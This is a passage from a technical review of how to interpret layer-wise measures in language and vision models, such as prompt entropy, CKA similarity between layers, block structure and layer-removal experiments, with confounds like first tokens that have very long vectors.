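| First token of length 1,000, the rest around a circle | 0.0011 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| No long token, but every token includes the same vector of length 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 4.58 |

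In the first prompt, the low raw entropy comes entirely from the first token. In the second, the other tokens lie in two directions, so entropy stays low in every column. In the third, each token is the sum of a shared vector and its own perpendicular unit vector. Deleting or scaling rows barely changes this prompt's entropy, and only centring reveals how much the tokens differ.

If the valley remains after all of these steps, that is good evidence that the tokens themselves become more concentrated. If it remains after deletion and scaling but disappears after centring, the layers have added a common vector to every token. If deleting the first token removes it, the rest of the prompt had no valley.

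*EntropyPrune* (2026) suggests that tokens other than the first can concentrate. It measured matrix-based entropy in models that read both images and text, using only the image tokens. In Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, entropy dropped sharply after the first layer on all eight datasets, and earlier measurements on two LLaVA models were similar. The first token of the prompt can't explain this drop because it isn't among the rows. But some image tokens could have very long vectors of their own, so scaling the rows would still be worthwhile.

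*ShiftRAG* (2026) measured how strongly the hidden states of different tokens align, and their effective rank, in Gemma2-9B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Alignment rose and effective rank fell with depth, most clearly in the late layers. Raw prompt entropy usually rises in those layers, possibly because the first token stops dominating, which raises the entropy even while the other tokens become more alike. Plotting raw entropy and effective rank for the same model and text, with and without the first token, would test this.

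Other comparisons of prompt entropy need the same check. Skean and colleagues found higher entropy in Qwen 2.5-Math, which had extra training on mathematics and step-by-step reasoning, than in the original Qwen 2.5. They infer that the math model keeps more context, but a shorter vector for the first token would also raise the entropy.

### Comparing with an untrained model

An untrained copy of the model, with random weights, shows how much of a fall in entropy comes from the architecture. Attention averages vectors from different tokens, and this alone can make them more alike. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues cite a proof that repeated attention without residual connections eventually makes all the token vectors point in the same direction.

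In Pythia, the valley that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured doesn't appear until about 1,000 steps into training, so the architecture can't be the sole cause. But this doesn't favour either interpretation, since a model could learn to compress text or to produce a token with a large norm.

Deleting the first token from both models makes the comparison more useful. If the remaining tokens have lower entropy in the trained model, training has concentrated them. Each curve should start from that model's own token vectors, because the vectors in a trained lookup table may already be less evenly spread than random ones. Using several random copies would show how much the result depends on the starting weights.

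### Compression and anisotropy

Researchers often report that compressed layers are also highly anisotropic, meaning that their hidden states are spread unevenly over directions. High anisotropy guarantees low prompt entropy, so it can't serve as independent evidence of compression. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measure anisotropy as the largest direction's share of the total. If that share is 0.9, the entropy of 100 tokens cannot exceed 0.78 nats, or 17% of its maximum.

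Zang, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Compression Hacking*, found a similar link with a different measure. They centre and normalise the token vectors, compute the eigenvalues λ of their covariance matrix, and define compression as −½ Σ ln λ and anisotropy as the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest. In each of four language models, the logarithm of anisotropy predicted compression well. They argue that much of this compression is illusory. The logarithm of a tiny eigenvalue is a large negative number, so directions that contain little except noise can dominate the score.

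This criticism doesn't apply to prompt entropy, which is barely affected by tiny directions but very sensitive to one huge direction. Suppose three directions have shares of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and a layer reduces the smallest to 0.0001 while the second rises to 0.4999. The logarithmic compression score rises from 3.0 to 5.3, but entropy falls only from 0.74 to 0.69 nats. A fall in both measures still doesn't prove compression, because a first token with a long vector can raise the largest eigenvalue and leave all the others relatively small.

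Zang and colleagues also tested whether their measures track how capable a model is. Across 18 models, the rank correlation between capability and the original compression score was 0.445. It rose to 0.917 when they used −Σ λ ln λ instead. This second score, which they call a refined compression metric, equals matrix-based entropy when the eigenvalues sum to one, so a high score means that the hidden states are more evenly spread. On that interpretation, the more capable models tended to be less compressed. A correlation across models from different families can have many causes, but this one does not support the idea that low entropy is a sign of a better model.

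### Reconstructing the input

None of these entropy tests can show that a layer has lost information about the text. Reconstructing the input can test for this. Prompts have been recovered exactly from GPT-2's hidden states, which suggests that an ordinary language model loses none of this information, even in the layers where entropy dips.

Nikolaou and colleagues also measured the distances between the hidden states of different prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two closest last-token states among 100,000 prompts were 0.001 apart at the first layer, 0.129 apart at the middle layer and 0.620 apart at the last. Vectors tend to get longer with depth, which may explain some of the increase. Even so, the closest states did not merge at mid-depth, where raw prompt entropy is very low. Storing the weights of three models at much lower precision did not make any final-layer states coincide either.

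The success rate depends heavily on the search. Słowikowski and Majewski recovered 97.5% of prompts exactly when they checked up to 10,000 candidates for each token. With up to 2,000 candidates and a shorter search, they recovered only 66.9%, though the hidden states were just as informative. Most of the errors involved common function words, whose starting vectors lie close together.

Their method can also detect a failed recovery without the original text. If every recovered token is right, running the tokens through the model reproduces the hidden states almost perfectly. After one wrong token, the accumulated error is about ten orders of magnitude larger by the end of the prompt. A large final error means that the search failed to find the input, but it doesn't show that the hidden states have lost that information.

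Exact recovery shows whether the information exists, but not how easily the rest of the network could use it. To measure this, researchers train a decoder of limited power on each layer. In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) studied convolutional image networks, which process an image through small overlapping windows. They trained a linear decoder to reconstruct a window's contents from the layer's output for it, then measured the fraction of the variation it recovered on new images. In seven of nine networks, the decoder recovered nearly all of the variation at the first layer but only 10% to 40% at the last.

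Spiridonov and colleagues repeated the test after replacing each layer's weights with random ones. Across 13 trained networks, the average difference in score between trained and random weights ranged from −0.10 to +0.04, so most of the loss came from the layer's shape and the data it received. Without this baseline, the fall would look like compression that the networks had learned. Recovery was poor mainly where the incoming data varied in more directions than the layer had outputs. Larger decoders recovered more from these layers, so the scores are lower limits on what the outputs contain.

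Their test compares each layer with its own input, not with the original image, so a layer can pass on everything it receives after earlier layers have discarded a lot of information. Multiplying the scores together doesn't give an estimate of how much of the image remains.

For a language model, the equivalent test is to train a decoder at each layer to identify the original tokens. The decoder should have access to the hidden states of the whole prompt, because attention can move information about one token into the vectors of later ones. It should be the same size at every layer, and the researcher should test it on new text and repeat the experiment with random weights. Similar accuracy before and inside the valley would show that the text remained equally accessible while entropy fell. If accuracy drops inside the valley, the researcher should try a larger decoder. If that closes the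 gap, the tokens are still recoverable but harder to decode.

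## Reading a profile of similarity between adjacent layers

A plot of adjacent-layer CKA against depth often stays close to 1 for most of the network and dips in a few places. Researchers tend to interpret a long run of high scores as a group of layers doing similar work, and a dip as the border between two specialised stages. *No Free Efficiency* (2026), a study of how more efficient training affects a model's vulnerability, interprets high CKA among late layers more cautiously, as evidence that they refine the features only a little. It adds that such layers are not necessarily copying their input. Even this weaker conclusion can be wrong, because a handful of inputs can determine the score.

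### Blocks of similar layers

The best-studied example comes from image classifiers. In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) trained residual networks of many depths and widths on small photographs and computed linear CKA between every pair of layers, not only neighbours. In the larger networks, a long run of consecutive layers had very high scores with one another, which appeared as a bright square on a heatmap. They called this block structure. Smaller networks also developed a block when trained on less data, so it seems to depend on a network's size relative to its data. Blocks also appeared in networks without residual connections, so those connections can't be the only cause.

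Some of the evidence fits the usual interpretation. In networks without a block, linear probes for the image's class improved steadily with depth, but inside a block they hardly improved. Nguyen and colleagues suggested that the layers might be redundant. However, the ReLU neurons inside the block were active about as often as those elsewhere, so each layer was still transforming its input nonlinearly.

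To explain the block, they used a version of the CKA formula based on principal components. A layer's first principal component is the direction along which its representations vary most, and each later component is the most variable direction perpendicular to the earlier ones.

```
CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ μⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)² / (√Σᵢ λᵢ² × √Σⱼ μⱼ²)
```

Here λᵢ and μⱼ are the variances along component i of one layer and component j of the other. The vectors uᵢ and vⱼ give each input's position along those components, scaled to length one. If the first component of each layer has nearly all of that layer's variance, the variances cancel and CKA is roughly (u₁ · v₁)². The score then depends almost entirely on the inputs' positions along those first components. Inside the blocks, the first component had most of the variance, and removing it before computing CKA nearly erased the blocks.

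*On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022) traces this component to a small group of images. They all had blue backgrounds in one network and white backgrounds in another with the same architecture but different random starting weights. Inside the block, these dominant images had much longer activation vectors than typical images, and plain blue or white squares had even longer ones. Leaving out the 10% of images with the largest values along the component removed the block in all three training runs examined, and in one run leaving out 1% was enough.

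High CKA in these networks therefore reflected a strong signal about background colour in all the layers, and was little guide to how they treated most of the images. The networks also didn't need the block to perform well. A training penalty on any layer whose first component had more than 20% of the variance removed the block without reducing accuracy, although Nguyen and colleagues caution that such a penalty may have other effects.

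On an adjacent-layer curve, a block like this looks like a plateau near 1. To test for it, a researcher can rank the inputs by vector length and recompute CKA without the longest 1%, then without the longest 10%. The experiments covered large networks trained on fairly small image datasets, so they don't show how common the problem is in language models. But a first token with a long vector could have the same effect as the blue backgrounds.

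### Small steps that add up

An adjacent-layer curve can also miss a large change that happens gradually. Suppose a network has 33 layers and CKA between each layer and the next is 0.97, so the curve is flat and near the top of the plot. If every layer adds an unrelated update that varies in the same directions and proportions as the residual stream, the scores multiply, and CKA between the first and last layers is 0.97³², or about 0.38. If the layers instead alternate between two arrangements of the tokens, the first and last layers are identical and their CKA is 1.

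The two networks have the same adjacent-layer curve but very different heatmaps. With gradual drift, the scores fall steadily with distance from the diagonal, while alternation produces a checkerboard. Drift can be much faster than in this example. Linear CKA is a cosine, and 0.97 corresponds to an angle of 14 degrees, so seven steps all in the same direction could reach 90 degrees, where CKA is 0.

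In *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations*, Mahaut and Baroni (2026) found both gradual and back-and-forth changes in real networks, using a measure based on nearest neighbours instead of CKA. For each of 10,000 images, they found the nearest neighbour at one layer and that neighbour's rank at another. Their score, information imbalance, is twice the average rank divided by the number of images. It is near 0 if the layers agree on nearest neighbours and near 1 if the layers are unrelated.

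In the vision transformer DINOv2, the imbalance between an early or late layer and another layer grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers separating them. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, was much less regular. Measured from its middle layer, the imbalance was about 0.2 at layer 5, 0.3 at layer 6 and below 0.2 at layer 7. A curve of similarity between adjacent layers could show this as two boundaries, even though the change at layer 6 had largely reversed by layer 7.

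Function can also change across layers when the profile is nearly uniform. The imbalance between any two layers of iGPT, a transformer that predicts an image's next pixel, was 0.15 or less. Yet Mahaut and Baroni found that its middle layers grouped images by meaning and its late layers no longer did. Small geometric changes were apparently enough to create this grouping and then undo it.

Computing the full matrix takes little extra work once the hidden states are available. A network with 36 layers has 630 pairs of layers, 35 of them adjacent. The scores for layers two, four and eight apart are a good place to start, because a lasting change is visible at all three distances.

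### The transition score

Goel and colleagues use the full matrix to locate borders. For each pair of neighbouring layers, they compare how similar the two are to every layer in the network:

```
δ(ℓ) = √ Σⱼ (CKA(ℓ+1, j) − CKA(ℓ, j))²
```

The score is the distance between two neighbouring rows of the layer-similarity matrix. It is large when two adjacent layers differ in their similarity to many other layers, which Goel and colleagues interpret as a border between compartments.

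The table shows what the score would be for three kinds of change in a 36-layer network. In every case, CKA between the two neighbouring layers is 0.97.

| Change | Transition score |
|---|---|
| Lasting border between two groups, with CKA of 1 inside each group | 0.18 |
| One unusual layer between layers that are all identical | 0.18 on entering and again on leaving |
| Steady drift through the whole network | 0.12 near the ends, 0.14 in the middle |

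The transition score distinguishes a border from steady drift, which adjacent-layer CKA can't do here. But a single unusual layer produces peaks as high as a lasting border does. If two peaks are adjacent, the CKA between the layers on either side of the pair shows whether the change lasted. The score also grows with the number of layers, so comparing models of different depths requires dividing it by the square root of that number.

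Goel and colleagues applied the score to instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen had two large compartments in the middle of the network and more transitions than Llama. In Llama, only the first and last layers stood out. They concluded that Llama's layers are more interchangeable.

The contrast might partly reflect the data preparation. Averaging down to 32 rows makes the ordinary estimator's chance score high. That chance score depends on how many directions each model uses, so it could differ between Qwen and Llama. Applying the debiased estimator to several thousand separate tokens would give a better comparison.

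### Following neighbouring layers through training

Even with the debiased estimator, borders may not stand out. In *Simplifying Neural Networks During Training*, Sciandra, Fonio and Esposito (2026) used that estimator to compare each layer with the next throughout the training of several image classifiers, to see whether CKA would identify the depth at which a network stops building features and starts sorting images into classes.

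They had already located this split with a measure that requires labels, the variation within classes divided by the variation between class averages. They treated layers where this ratio had risen since the first epoch as building features, and layers where it had fallen as part of the classifier.

In ResNet18, trained on ten classes of small photographs, CKA was lowest at layers 6 and 7, close to the average split of 7.4. In VGG11, a convolutional network without residual connections, trained on 100 classes, CKA was lowest at layer 4, before the split. The lowest CKA consistently matched the split only in the residual networks. In many cases, the scores were so uniformly high that a local minimum meant little.

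This disagreement doesn't prove CKA wrong. The label-based measure is an imperfect standard, since a higher ratio means the classes overlap more, which is an odd sign that layers are building useful features. Sciandra and colleagues also found that networks cut at several depths performed well, so there may be no single correct border.

They suggest that results were clearer for the residual networks because there they compared whole blocks of layers instead of single layers, so more change accumulated between measurements. If so, the depth of a dip depends on the spacing of the measurements. If CKA falls steadily by a factor of 0.97 per layer, it is 0.94 across two layers and 0.89 across four. A dip to 0.89 in a curve that measures every fourth layer may therefore reflect no more change per layer than a flat line at 0.97 in a curve that measures every layer.

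### Comparing the outputs before the addition

The running sum can't easily explain the regions of high similarity that Verma and colleagues found among feed-forward outputs. These regions are better evidence of related computations than similarity in the residual stream is. However, each feed-forward component receives a different input, so similar outputs don't mean that two components compute the same function.

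Verma and colleagues suggest that the similarity may help explain why neighbouring feed-forward components can share one set of weights. They merged a third of these components in each model and then retrained it briefly. The choice of components made a clear difference before retraining but little afterwards. In the image classifier, the group that performed best before retraining reached 79.2% accuracy afterwards, while three randomly chosen groups reached between 78.5% and 79.5%. Retraining may have mattered more than the initial similarity of the outputs.

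Comparing outputs doesn't solve the problem of extreme tokens. In Llama 2 7B, the feed-forward outputs that create and later cancel the first token's massive activation are nearly the same apart from their sign. Reversing the sign of every value in an output doesn't change its Gram matrix, so if this token dominates both outputs, CKA between them will be close to 1 even though the second cancels the activation the first created.

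### One long token

A single token can also make two unrelated layers look almost identical. Suppose that a prompt has 101 tokens. At one layer, the first token has length L along one feature, and each of the other 100 is either 1 or −1 along a second feature. Another layer has the same long token, but its pattern of 1s and −1s is uncorrelated with the earlier one. Without the first token, CKA between the layers is 0. With it,

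CKA = 1 / (1 + (101/L²)²)

The score is about 0.5 when L is 10, passes 0.999 when L is about 57, and reaches 0.9999 when L is 100. The first token's variance grows with L², and because CKA multiplies the variances from the two layers, the token's contribution grows with L⁴ while that of the other tokens stays the same. The score can be this high even if the long token points in different directions at the two layers, because CKA compares the relationships between tokens rather than their directions.

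The opposite error occurs where the long token first appears. If its length rises from 1 to 100 and nothing else changes, CKA drops to 0.02. The table gives both cases and a third that pools ten such prompts. Each long token has length 100 and is perpendicular to the ordinary tokens.

| Hidden states at the two layers | Ordinary CKA | Debiased CKA | Ordinary CKA without first tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
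| One prompt, long token at both layers, other tokens unrelated | 0.9999 | −0.01 | 0 |
| One prompt, long token at one layer only, other tokens unchanged | 0.02 | 1 | 1 |
| Ten prompts, long tokens at both layers, other tokens unrelated | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0 |

Debiasing works for a single prompt because it leaves out each token's product with itself, and the long token has its effect here through that product. It fails for the pooled prompts because their first tokens have the same long vector, and the products between different first tokens remain. Nguyen and colleagues also used the debiased estimator and still found blocks, because many images shared the same dominant direction. Deleting the extreme rows works in all three cases.

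When the first token's vector is very long, the adjacent-layer curve stays near 1 between two sharp drops, one where the vector grows and one where it shrinks again. The Llama-3.1-8B heatmap has roughly this shape, and in the closely related Llama-3-8B the first token's vector is very long at almost every layer. But Goel and colleagues kept only 30% of token positions, so they may have excluded the first token. Repeating the comparison with and without it would show whether it affects the similarity values.

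Extreme inputs other than first tokens can also strongly affect CKA. Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*, took 10,000 image representations from a vision transformer and moved 2% of them in random directions. As they moved these points farther away, CKA between the original and altered sets fell almost to zero, although the other 98% were unchanged.

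One proposed score depends only on the order of distances. It is the share of token triplets (A, B, C) for which two layers agree on whether A is closer to B or to C. Unrelated layers score about 0.5, whatever the number of tokens or features. Changing 2% of the tokens can alter the score by at most about 0.06, because about 94% of triplets contain none of them. A random sample of about 18,500 triplets estimates the score to within 0.01 with at least 95% probability. If CKA drops sharply but the triplet score barely moves, a few extreme tokens are the likely cause.

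The triplet score can also reveal changes that CKA misses when the inputs form distant groups. Soares and colleagues describe two clusters of points that are far apart. Shuffling the points inside one cluster destroys its internal arrangement, but CKA approaches 1 as the gap between the clusters widens. Similarly, if a table combines tokens from program code and English prose, the CKA curve could look flat even through a layer that rearranged the words within every sentence. Computing CKA separately for code and prose would expose the change.

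### Directions with little variance

CKA can miss important changes even when no token is extreme, because it gives the most weight to the directions with the most variance. Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, showed that replacing one principal component with noise of equal variance lowers CKA by that component's share of the sum of squared variances. If a layer has 90% of its variance along one component and 10% along another, replacing the smaller one with noise gives a CKA of 0.81/0.82, or about 0.99. The curve therefore barely moves even though everything the smaller component represented is gone.

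They also created artificial data by starting with random numbers and adjusting them to maximise their similarity to recordings from monkeys' brains. For one set of recordings, CKA came close to 1, but a decoder still recovered less about the monkey's task from the artificial data than from the recordings. The artificial data matched the recordings in the directions with high variance but missed other directions that carried information about the task.

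Angular Procrustes similarity is more sensitive to small components than CKA is. It finds the rotation that best aligns two tables and scores the angle that remains between them. In the 90% and 10% example, it gives 0.71. Cloos and colleagues compared the two measures and found that, in one dataset, a high Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA, but Procrustes scores could vary widely when CKA was high.

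Procrustes isn't always a better guide to function than CKA. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, checked whether larger differences in similarity went with larger differences in performance. CKA failed a basic test of sensitivity to the loss of principal components, but on image tasks it tracked performance about as well as Procrustes.

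CKA can miss a change in low-variance directions, leaving the curve flat. It may have missed such a change where the curve is flat but the results of supervised probes or the model's predictions change noticeably. Removing the first few principal components from both layers and recomputing CKA will show whether the lower-variance directions changed there.

### Different scores for the same behaviour

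Researchers can also change CKA without changing a network's outputs. In a plain ReLU network, multiplying one neuron's incoming weights and bias by 1,000 and dividing its outgoing weights by 1,000 leaves those outputs the same. But the neuron's activity then dominates the layer's variance, so the layer's CKA with its neighbours can change completely.

Davari and colleagues did something similar on a larger scale. According to the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), they modified the representations at several layers to produce CKA scores chosen in advance, while the networks' behaviour stayed almost the same. A heatmap pattern alone therefore can't establish what the layers do. Ordinary training doesn't aim for a particular CKA pattern, so this result doesn't make every pattern meaningless. But an ordinary change in training can also remove a striking pattern without reducing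 accuracy, as Nguyen and colleagues found when they trained networks with a variance penalty.

The altered scores can form any shape, so this problem can't be detected from the curve. Detecting it requires a test of behaviour, such as model stitching. Researchers connect the early layers of one network to the later layers of another, usually through a small trained layer, and measure how well the combination performs. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) compares this approach with CKA and finds CKA values harder to interpret. Within a single network, the closest equivalent is to pass one layer's output directly to a later layer, skipping those in between.

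## Checking the reading by removing layers

CKA can show that a layer changes the hidden states very little, but not how much the rest of the network depends on that change. To measure this dependence, researchers have to intervene. In the small transformer, they could skip the first layer, so that "ferry" enters the second layer as (2, 0, 1) instead of (1, 1, 2), and see how much the predictions change.

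Most of these experiments measure damage with KL divergence or perplexity. KL divergence compares the model's predicted probabilities before and after the intervention, and is zero when they match. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts real text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as an even choice among 20 tokens.

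### What each intervention can establish

| Intervention | What it tests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Skip one layer | Whether the output changes without that layer's update | Whether later layers compensated |
| Swap two neighbours | Whether their order matters | Whether the model needs either of them |
| Delete a block of layers | Whether the model can do without all of them at once | Which layer's absence caused the damage |
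| Replace a block with a fitted linear map | Whether something much simpler could do the block's work | How the block does it |
| Remove two signals, then restore one | Whether each can stand in for the other | Why one restores more than the other |

When a layer is skipped and only the final output is checked, the layer can seem to do nothing because later layers have repaired the damage. Rezaei Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026), in *Is One Layer Enough?*, studied six models that make predictions from tables of data. They trained a separate output head for every layer, skipped one layer at a time, and measured prediction quality at each later layer. When they skipped a middle or late layer, the predictions often got worse immediately afterwards and then recovered a few layers later, which they call self-repair. Later layers did not repair the damage from skipping an early layer.

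Skipping a layer can also exaggerate its importance, because the layers after it receive inputs unlike any in training. The damage includes the errors those layers make on unfamiliar inputs as well as the loss of the skipped layer's update.

The effect of skipping several layers is not simply the sum of the effects of skipping each one. If two layers can each compensate for the loss of the other, skipping either one doesn't hurt performance, but removing both could ruin it. Testing whether a block can be removed therefore requires skipping all its layers together.

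### Computation that layers produce only together

Kim and Lim, in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, measure how much one layer's update depends on another layer having run first. For two neighbouring layers, they compare the second layer's actual update with the one it would make if the first were skipped:

δ = g₂(h + g₁(h)) − g₂(h)

Here h is the hidden state before both layers, and g₁ and g₂ are the updates that the layers add. The score is the length of δ divided by the length of the second layer's actual update.

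Suppose the first layer changes "ferry" from (2, 0, 1) to (1, 1, 2), and the second layer then adds (0, 2, 0). If the second layer would have added (0, 1, 0) to the original (2, 0, 1), then δ is (0, 1, 0) and the score is 0.5. A score of zero would mean the second layer adds the same vector with or without the first.

The method extends to longer sequences of layers. For three layers, Kim and Lim start from the output with all three active, subtract the outputs for the three pairs, add the outputs for each single layer, and subtract the unchanged input. The remainder is the effect that appears only when all three layers act together. The calculation needs a separate run for every subset of layers, so three layers take 8 runs and six take 64.

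They computed the score for runs of two to six neighbouring layers in five Pythia models, OLMo-1B and Amber-7B. In all 35 combinations of model and run length, the score was higher at the end of training than at the earliest checkpoint. In Pythia-6.9B it rose from 0.30 to 0.54 for pairs, and from 0.02 to 1.40 for runs of six. The rise for long runs is harder to interpret because those scores combine dozens of outputs from networks with layers removed, and trained layers may react more strongly than random ones when their usual inputs are missing.

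To test whether this joint computation matters, they subtracted it from the residual stream and, for comparison, subtracted a random vector of the same length. Subtracting the joint part did more damage in all 35 cases. In Pythia-6.9B, subtracting the joint part for runs of three layers multiplied perplexity by 809, while the random vector only doubled it. The gap was much smaller in Amber-7B, where subtracting the joint part for runs of four layers multiplied perplexity by 1.1, compared with 1.04 for the random vector.

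A random vector is a weak control because, in a space of 4,096 dimensions, it is nearly perpendicular to most of the directions that later layers use. Subtracting almost any real signal would therefore do more damage. Subtracting the joint component of a different token would be a fairer comparison.

Kim and Lim then compared their pairwise score with CKA. The rank correlation was negative in all seven models, from −0.19 in Pythia-6.9B to −0.66 in Pythia-1B, so layers with more similar hidden states tended to depend less on each other. This partly supports the usual reading of high CKA, but the size of the updates could produce much of the correlation. When updates are small relative to the residual stream, CKA stays high and one layer's update barely changes what the next layer receives.

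### Where CKA chose well and where it failed

In a more practical test, Kim and Lim removed blocks of two, three or four consecutive layers, chosen for either low joint computation or high CKA. They also removed the blocks with the lowest CKA, which should do the most damage if similarity is a good guide to which layers can be removed.

In the Pythia models, the two ways of choosing a safe block usually gave similar results, with perplexities within 8% of each other in 10 of 15 cases. CKA had a slight advantage, as the high-CKA block gave the lower perplexity in 12 cases and the low-coordination block in two. In the remaining case, both methods chose the same block.

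Amber-7B was different. The table compares it with Pythia-6.9B, which also has 32 layers.

| Model and original perplexity | Layers removed | Lowest joint computation | Highest CKA | Lowest CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B, 19.3 | 2 | 35.8 | 32.4 | 178.5 |
| | 3 | 35.6 | 34.7 | 4,858.9 |
| | 4 | 39.7 | 38.8 | 785.4 |
| Amber-7B, 11.0 | 2 | 23.8 | 55.7 | 26.9 |
| | 3 | 33.3 | 32.1 | 25.7 |
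| | 4 | 40.7 | 49.9 | 34.8 |

In Amber, removing the most similar layers did more damage than removing the least similar ones at every block size. Across all possible blocks, CKA was almost uncorrelated with the damage, with rank correlations of +0.18, +0.01 and −0.07 for the three block sizes. If CKA were a useful guide, these values would be clearly negative, as they were in Pythia, where they ranged from −0.44 to −0.81. Joint computation predicted the damage in Amber better, with correlations of 0.57, 0.49 and 0.32 in the expected direction.

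The high-CKA blocks were in the same places in both models, but removing layers 27 and 28 multiplied perplexity by 1.7 in Pythia-6.9B and by 5.1 in Amber. Removing layer 29 as well lowered Amber's perplexity from 55.7 to 32.1. Layer 29 apparently makes predictions worse when it doesn't receive what layers 27 and 28 normally add. Similarity scores between hidden states in the intact model would not reveal this.

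CKA's success in Pythia is also less impressive than it looks, because the lowest-CKA blocks were in the early layers in 13 of 15 cases, and removing early layers harms language models most. A simple rule of keeping the first few layers would have avoided most of the same severe failures. A better test would exclude the early layers and check whether CKA still ranks the others correctly.

Even the best two-layer cut that either method found multiplied perplexity by 1.65 to 2.5, depending on the model. These are base models without retraining, and the results suggest that "redundant" is too strong a word for layers with high CKA.

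### Similar signals that cannot replace each other

*Ablate and Rescue* (Peng, Rai and colleagues, 2026) describes a different experiment, which removes two similar signals and restores one. The researchers trained a language model with 781 million parameters and four parallel residual streams instead of one. Each layer reads a weighted mixture of the streams and distributes its update among them. In the middle layers, the streams formed two groups, with high CKA within each group.

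For each pair of streams, the researchers set both to zero at one layer, measured the damage as the KL divergence from the intact model, then restored one of the two from a saved copy. If restoring either stream repairs most of the damage, the two are largely interchangeable. Restoring stream 0 of the pair 0 and 2 repaired 81% of the damage on average, and restoring stream 2 repaired 75%. Streams 1 and 3 were also fairly similar, but the averages were 67% for stream 1 and 82% for stream 3.

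One reason could be scale, which CKA ignores, as one stream may contribute much more than the other to the next layer's input. The experiment concerns parallel streams at the same depth in a single model, so it provides little evidence about how often neighbouring layers differ in this way. The method would also be useful for layers, because skipping two neighbours and then restoring each in turn would show whether one update can substitute for both.

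In *Beyond Adjacent Layers*, Usama and Jung (2026) grouped layers by similarity and kept one from each group. They averaged the hidden states over tokens for 512 short texts, computed linear CKA between all pairs of layers in 13 language models, and counted the pairs that scored at least 0.8. Among these, there were between 3.6 and 15.9 non-adjacent pairs for every adjacent pair.

That ratio mostly reflects how many distant pairs there are. Neighbouring layers were still much more likely to be similar. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, 26 of the 27 neighbouring pairs passed the threshold (96%), compared with 125 of the 351 others (36%). The threshold may also be too low for the sample size, since the chance score for 512 rows and 3,584 evenly used columns is about 0.87. Debiased scores would show whether it is.

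In a compression test, Usama and Jung cut Qwen2.5-7B from 28 layers to 14 and retrained it briefly. Perplexity was 35.0 when they grouped layers by cosine similarity and 48.9 when they used CKA, compared with 6.7 for the full model. They used CKA for four of the 13 models because cosine similarity produced very uneven groups.

They attribute the advantage of cosine similarity to the fact that it compares individual samples. A simpler explanation is that it detects rotation, which CKA ignores. If a block rotates all the hidden states together, the later layers have weights trained on the rotated states. Deleting the block leaves the tokens' hidden states correctly arranged relative to one another, but pointing in the wrong directions for those weights.

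Similarity was also a poor guide to which layer to keep. With the same groups of layers in Llama-3.1-8B, keeping the layer in each group that was most similar to the others gave a perplexity of 450, while keeping the one that changed its input the most gave 35. The most typical layer in a group of similar layers may therefore be the least useful one, because the others differ from it in the computations that matter.

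### How much language models tolerate

There is also good evidence that many middle layers matter little on their own. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that only the first layer was crucial, and that deleting any other single layer barely raised perplexity.

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, skipped individual layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models, without retraining. The models generally kept between 72% and 95% of their original prediction accuracy, and deeper models were more robust. Skipping or swapping the first layer ruined performance, as did swapping the last two layers in Pythia. In the middle of the network, swapping two layers did less harm than skipping one.

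This last result bears on specialisation, because swapping two neighbouring layers should do serious damage if the second depends on what the first produces. Lad and colleagues suggest that residual connections let a network behave partly like a collection of shallower networks that jointly determine the output, so that losing one changes little. GPT-2 was more robust than Pythia, perhaps because its training randomly switched off parts of the network, which encourages redundancy. Its layers also have fewer parameters, so each deletion removes less.

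In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) skipped one layer of Llama 3.1 70B at a time while it processed ten school mathematics problems, and measured how much each later layer's update changed. They recorded the largest change over all tokens and problems, so that a layer would count as influential even if the model used it only rarely.

Skipping a layer in the first half of the network changed later updates a lot, while skipping one in the second half changed them much less. In a second experiment, the researchers skipped a layer only for the early part of the text and measured the effect on later tokens. Skipping a layer in the second half then had almost no effect, except for a few layers near the output.

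The layers in the second half still mattered about as much as earlier ones for the prediction at the current token. Csordás and colleagues conclude that these layers refine that prediction largely independently of one another, instead of building intermediate results for other layers to use. These layers' updates were also small relative to the residual stream, except in the last few layers.

CKA can mislead someone who wants to remove layers, because a late layer with a small update will usually have high CKA and little joint computation with its neighbours, yet its update may go almost directly into the prediction. Kim and Lim make the same point about their own measure, noting that a layer that acts alone can still contribute a lot.

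Csordás and colleagues also fitted linear maps from each layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to each layer of the 14B version. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the larger model spreads similar work over more, smaller steps. Adjacent-layer CKA can miss this kind of gradual change.

A layer can also look dispensable because the test doesn't require it. Csordás and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing half of a model's layers had little effect on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge but a larger effect on mathematics.

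### Models for tables and robots

Some of the largest cuts in depth come from models that make predictions from tables. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow*, Cannistraci and Vogt (2026) replaced half of the transformer blocks in eight such models with a single affine map fitted on unlabelled data. The map multiplies each hidden state by a matrix and adds a vector. Over 163 benchmark datasets, the median drop in score was at most 0.002, on a scale where random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect classification scores 1.

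When the researchers kept only one block and left out the map, most of the models fell to chance. With the map, six of the eight models lost 0.026 or less on average. So the deleted blocks performed a transformation that was necessary but simple enough for one matrix to approximate.

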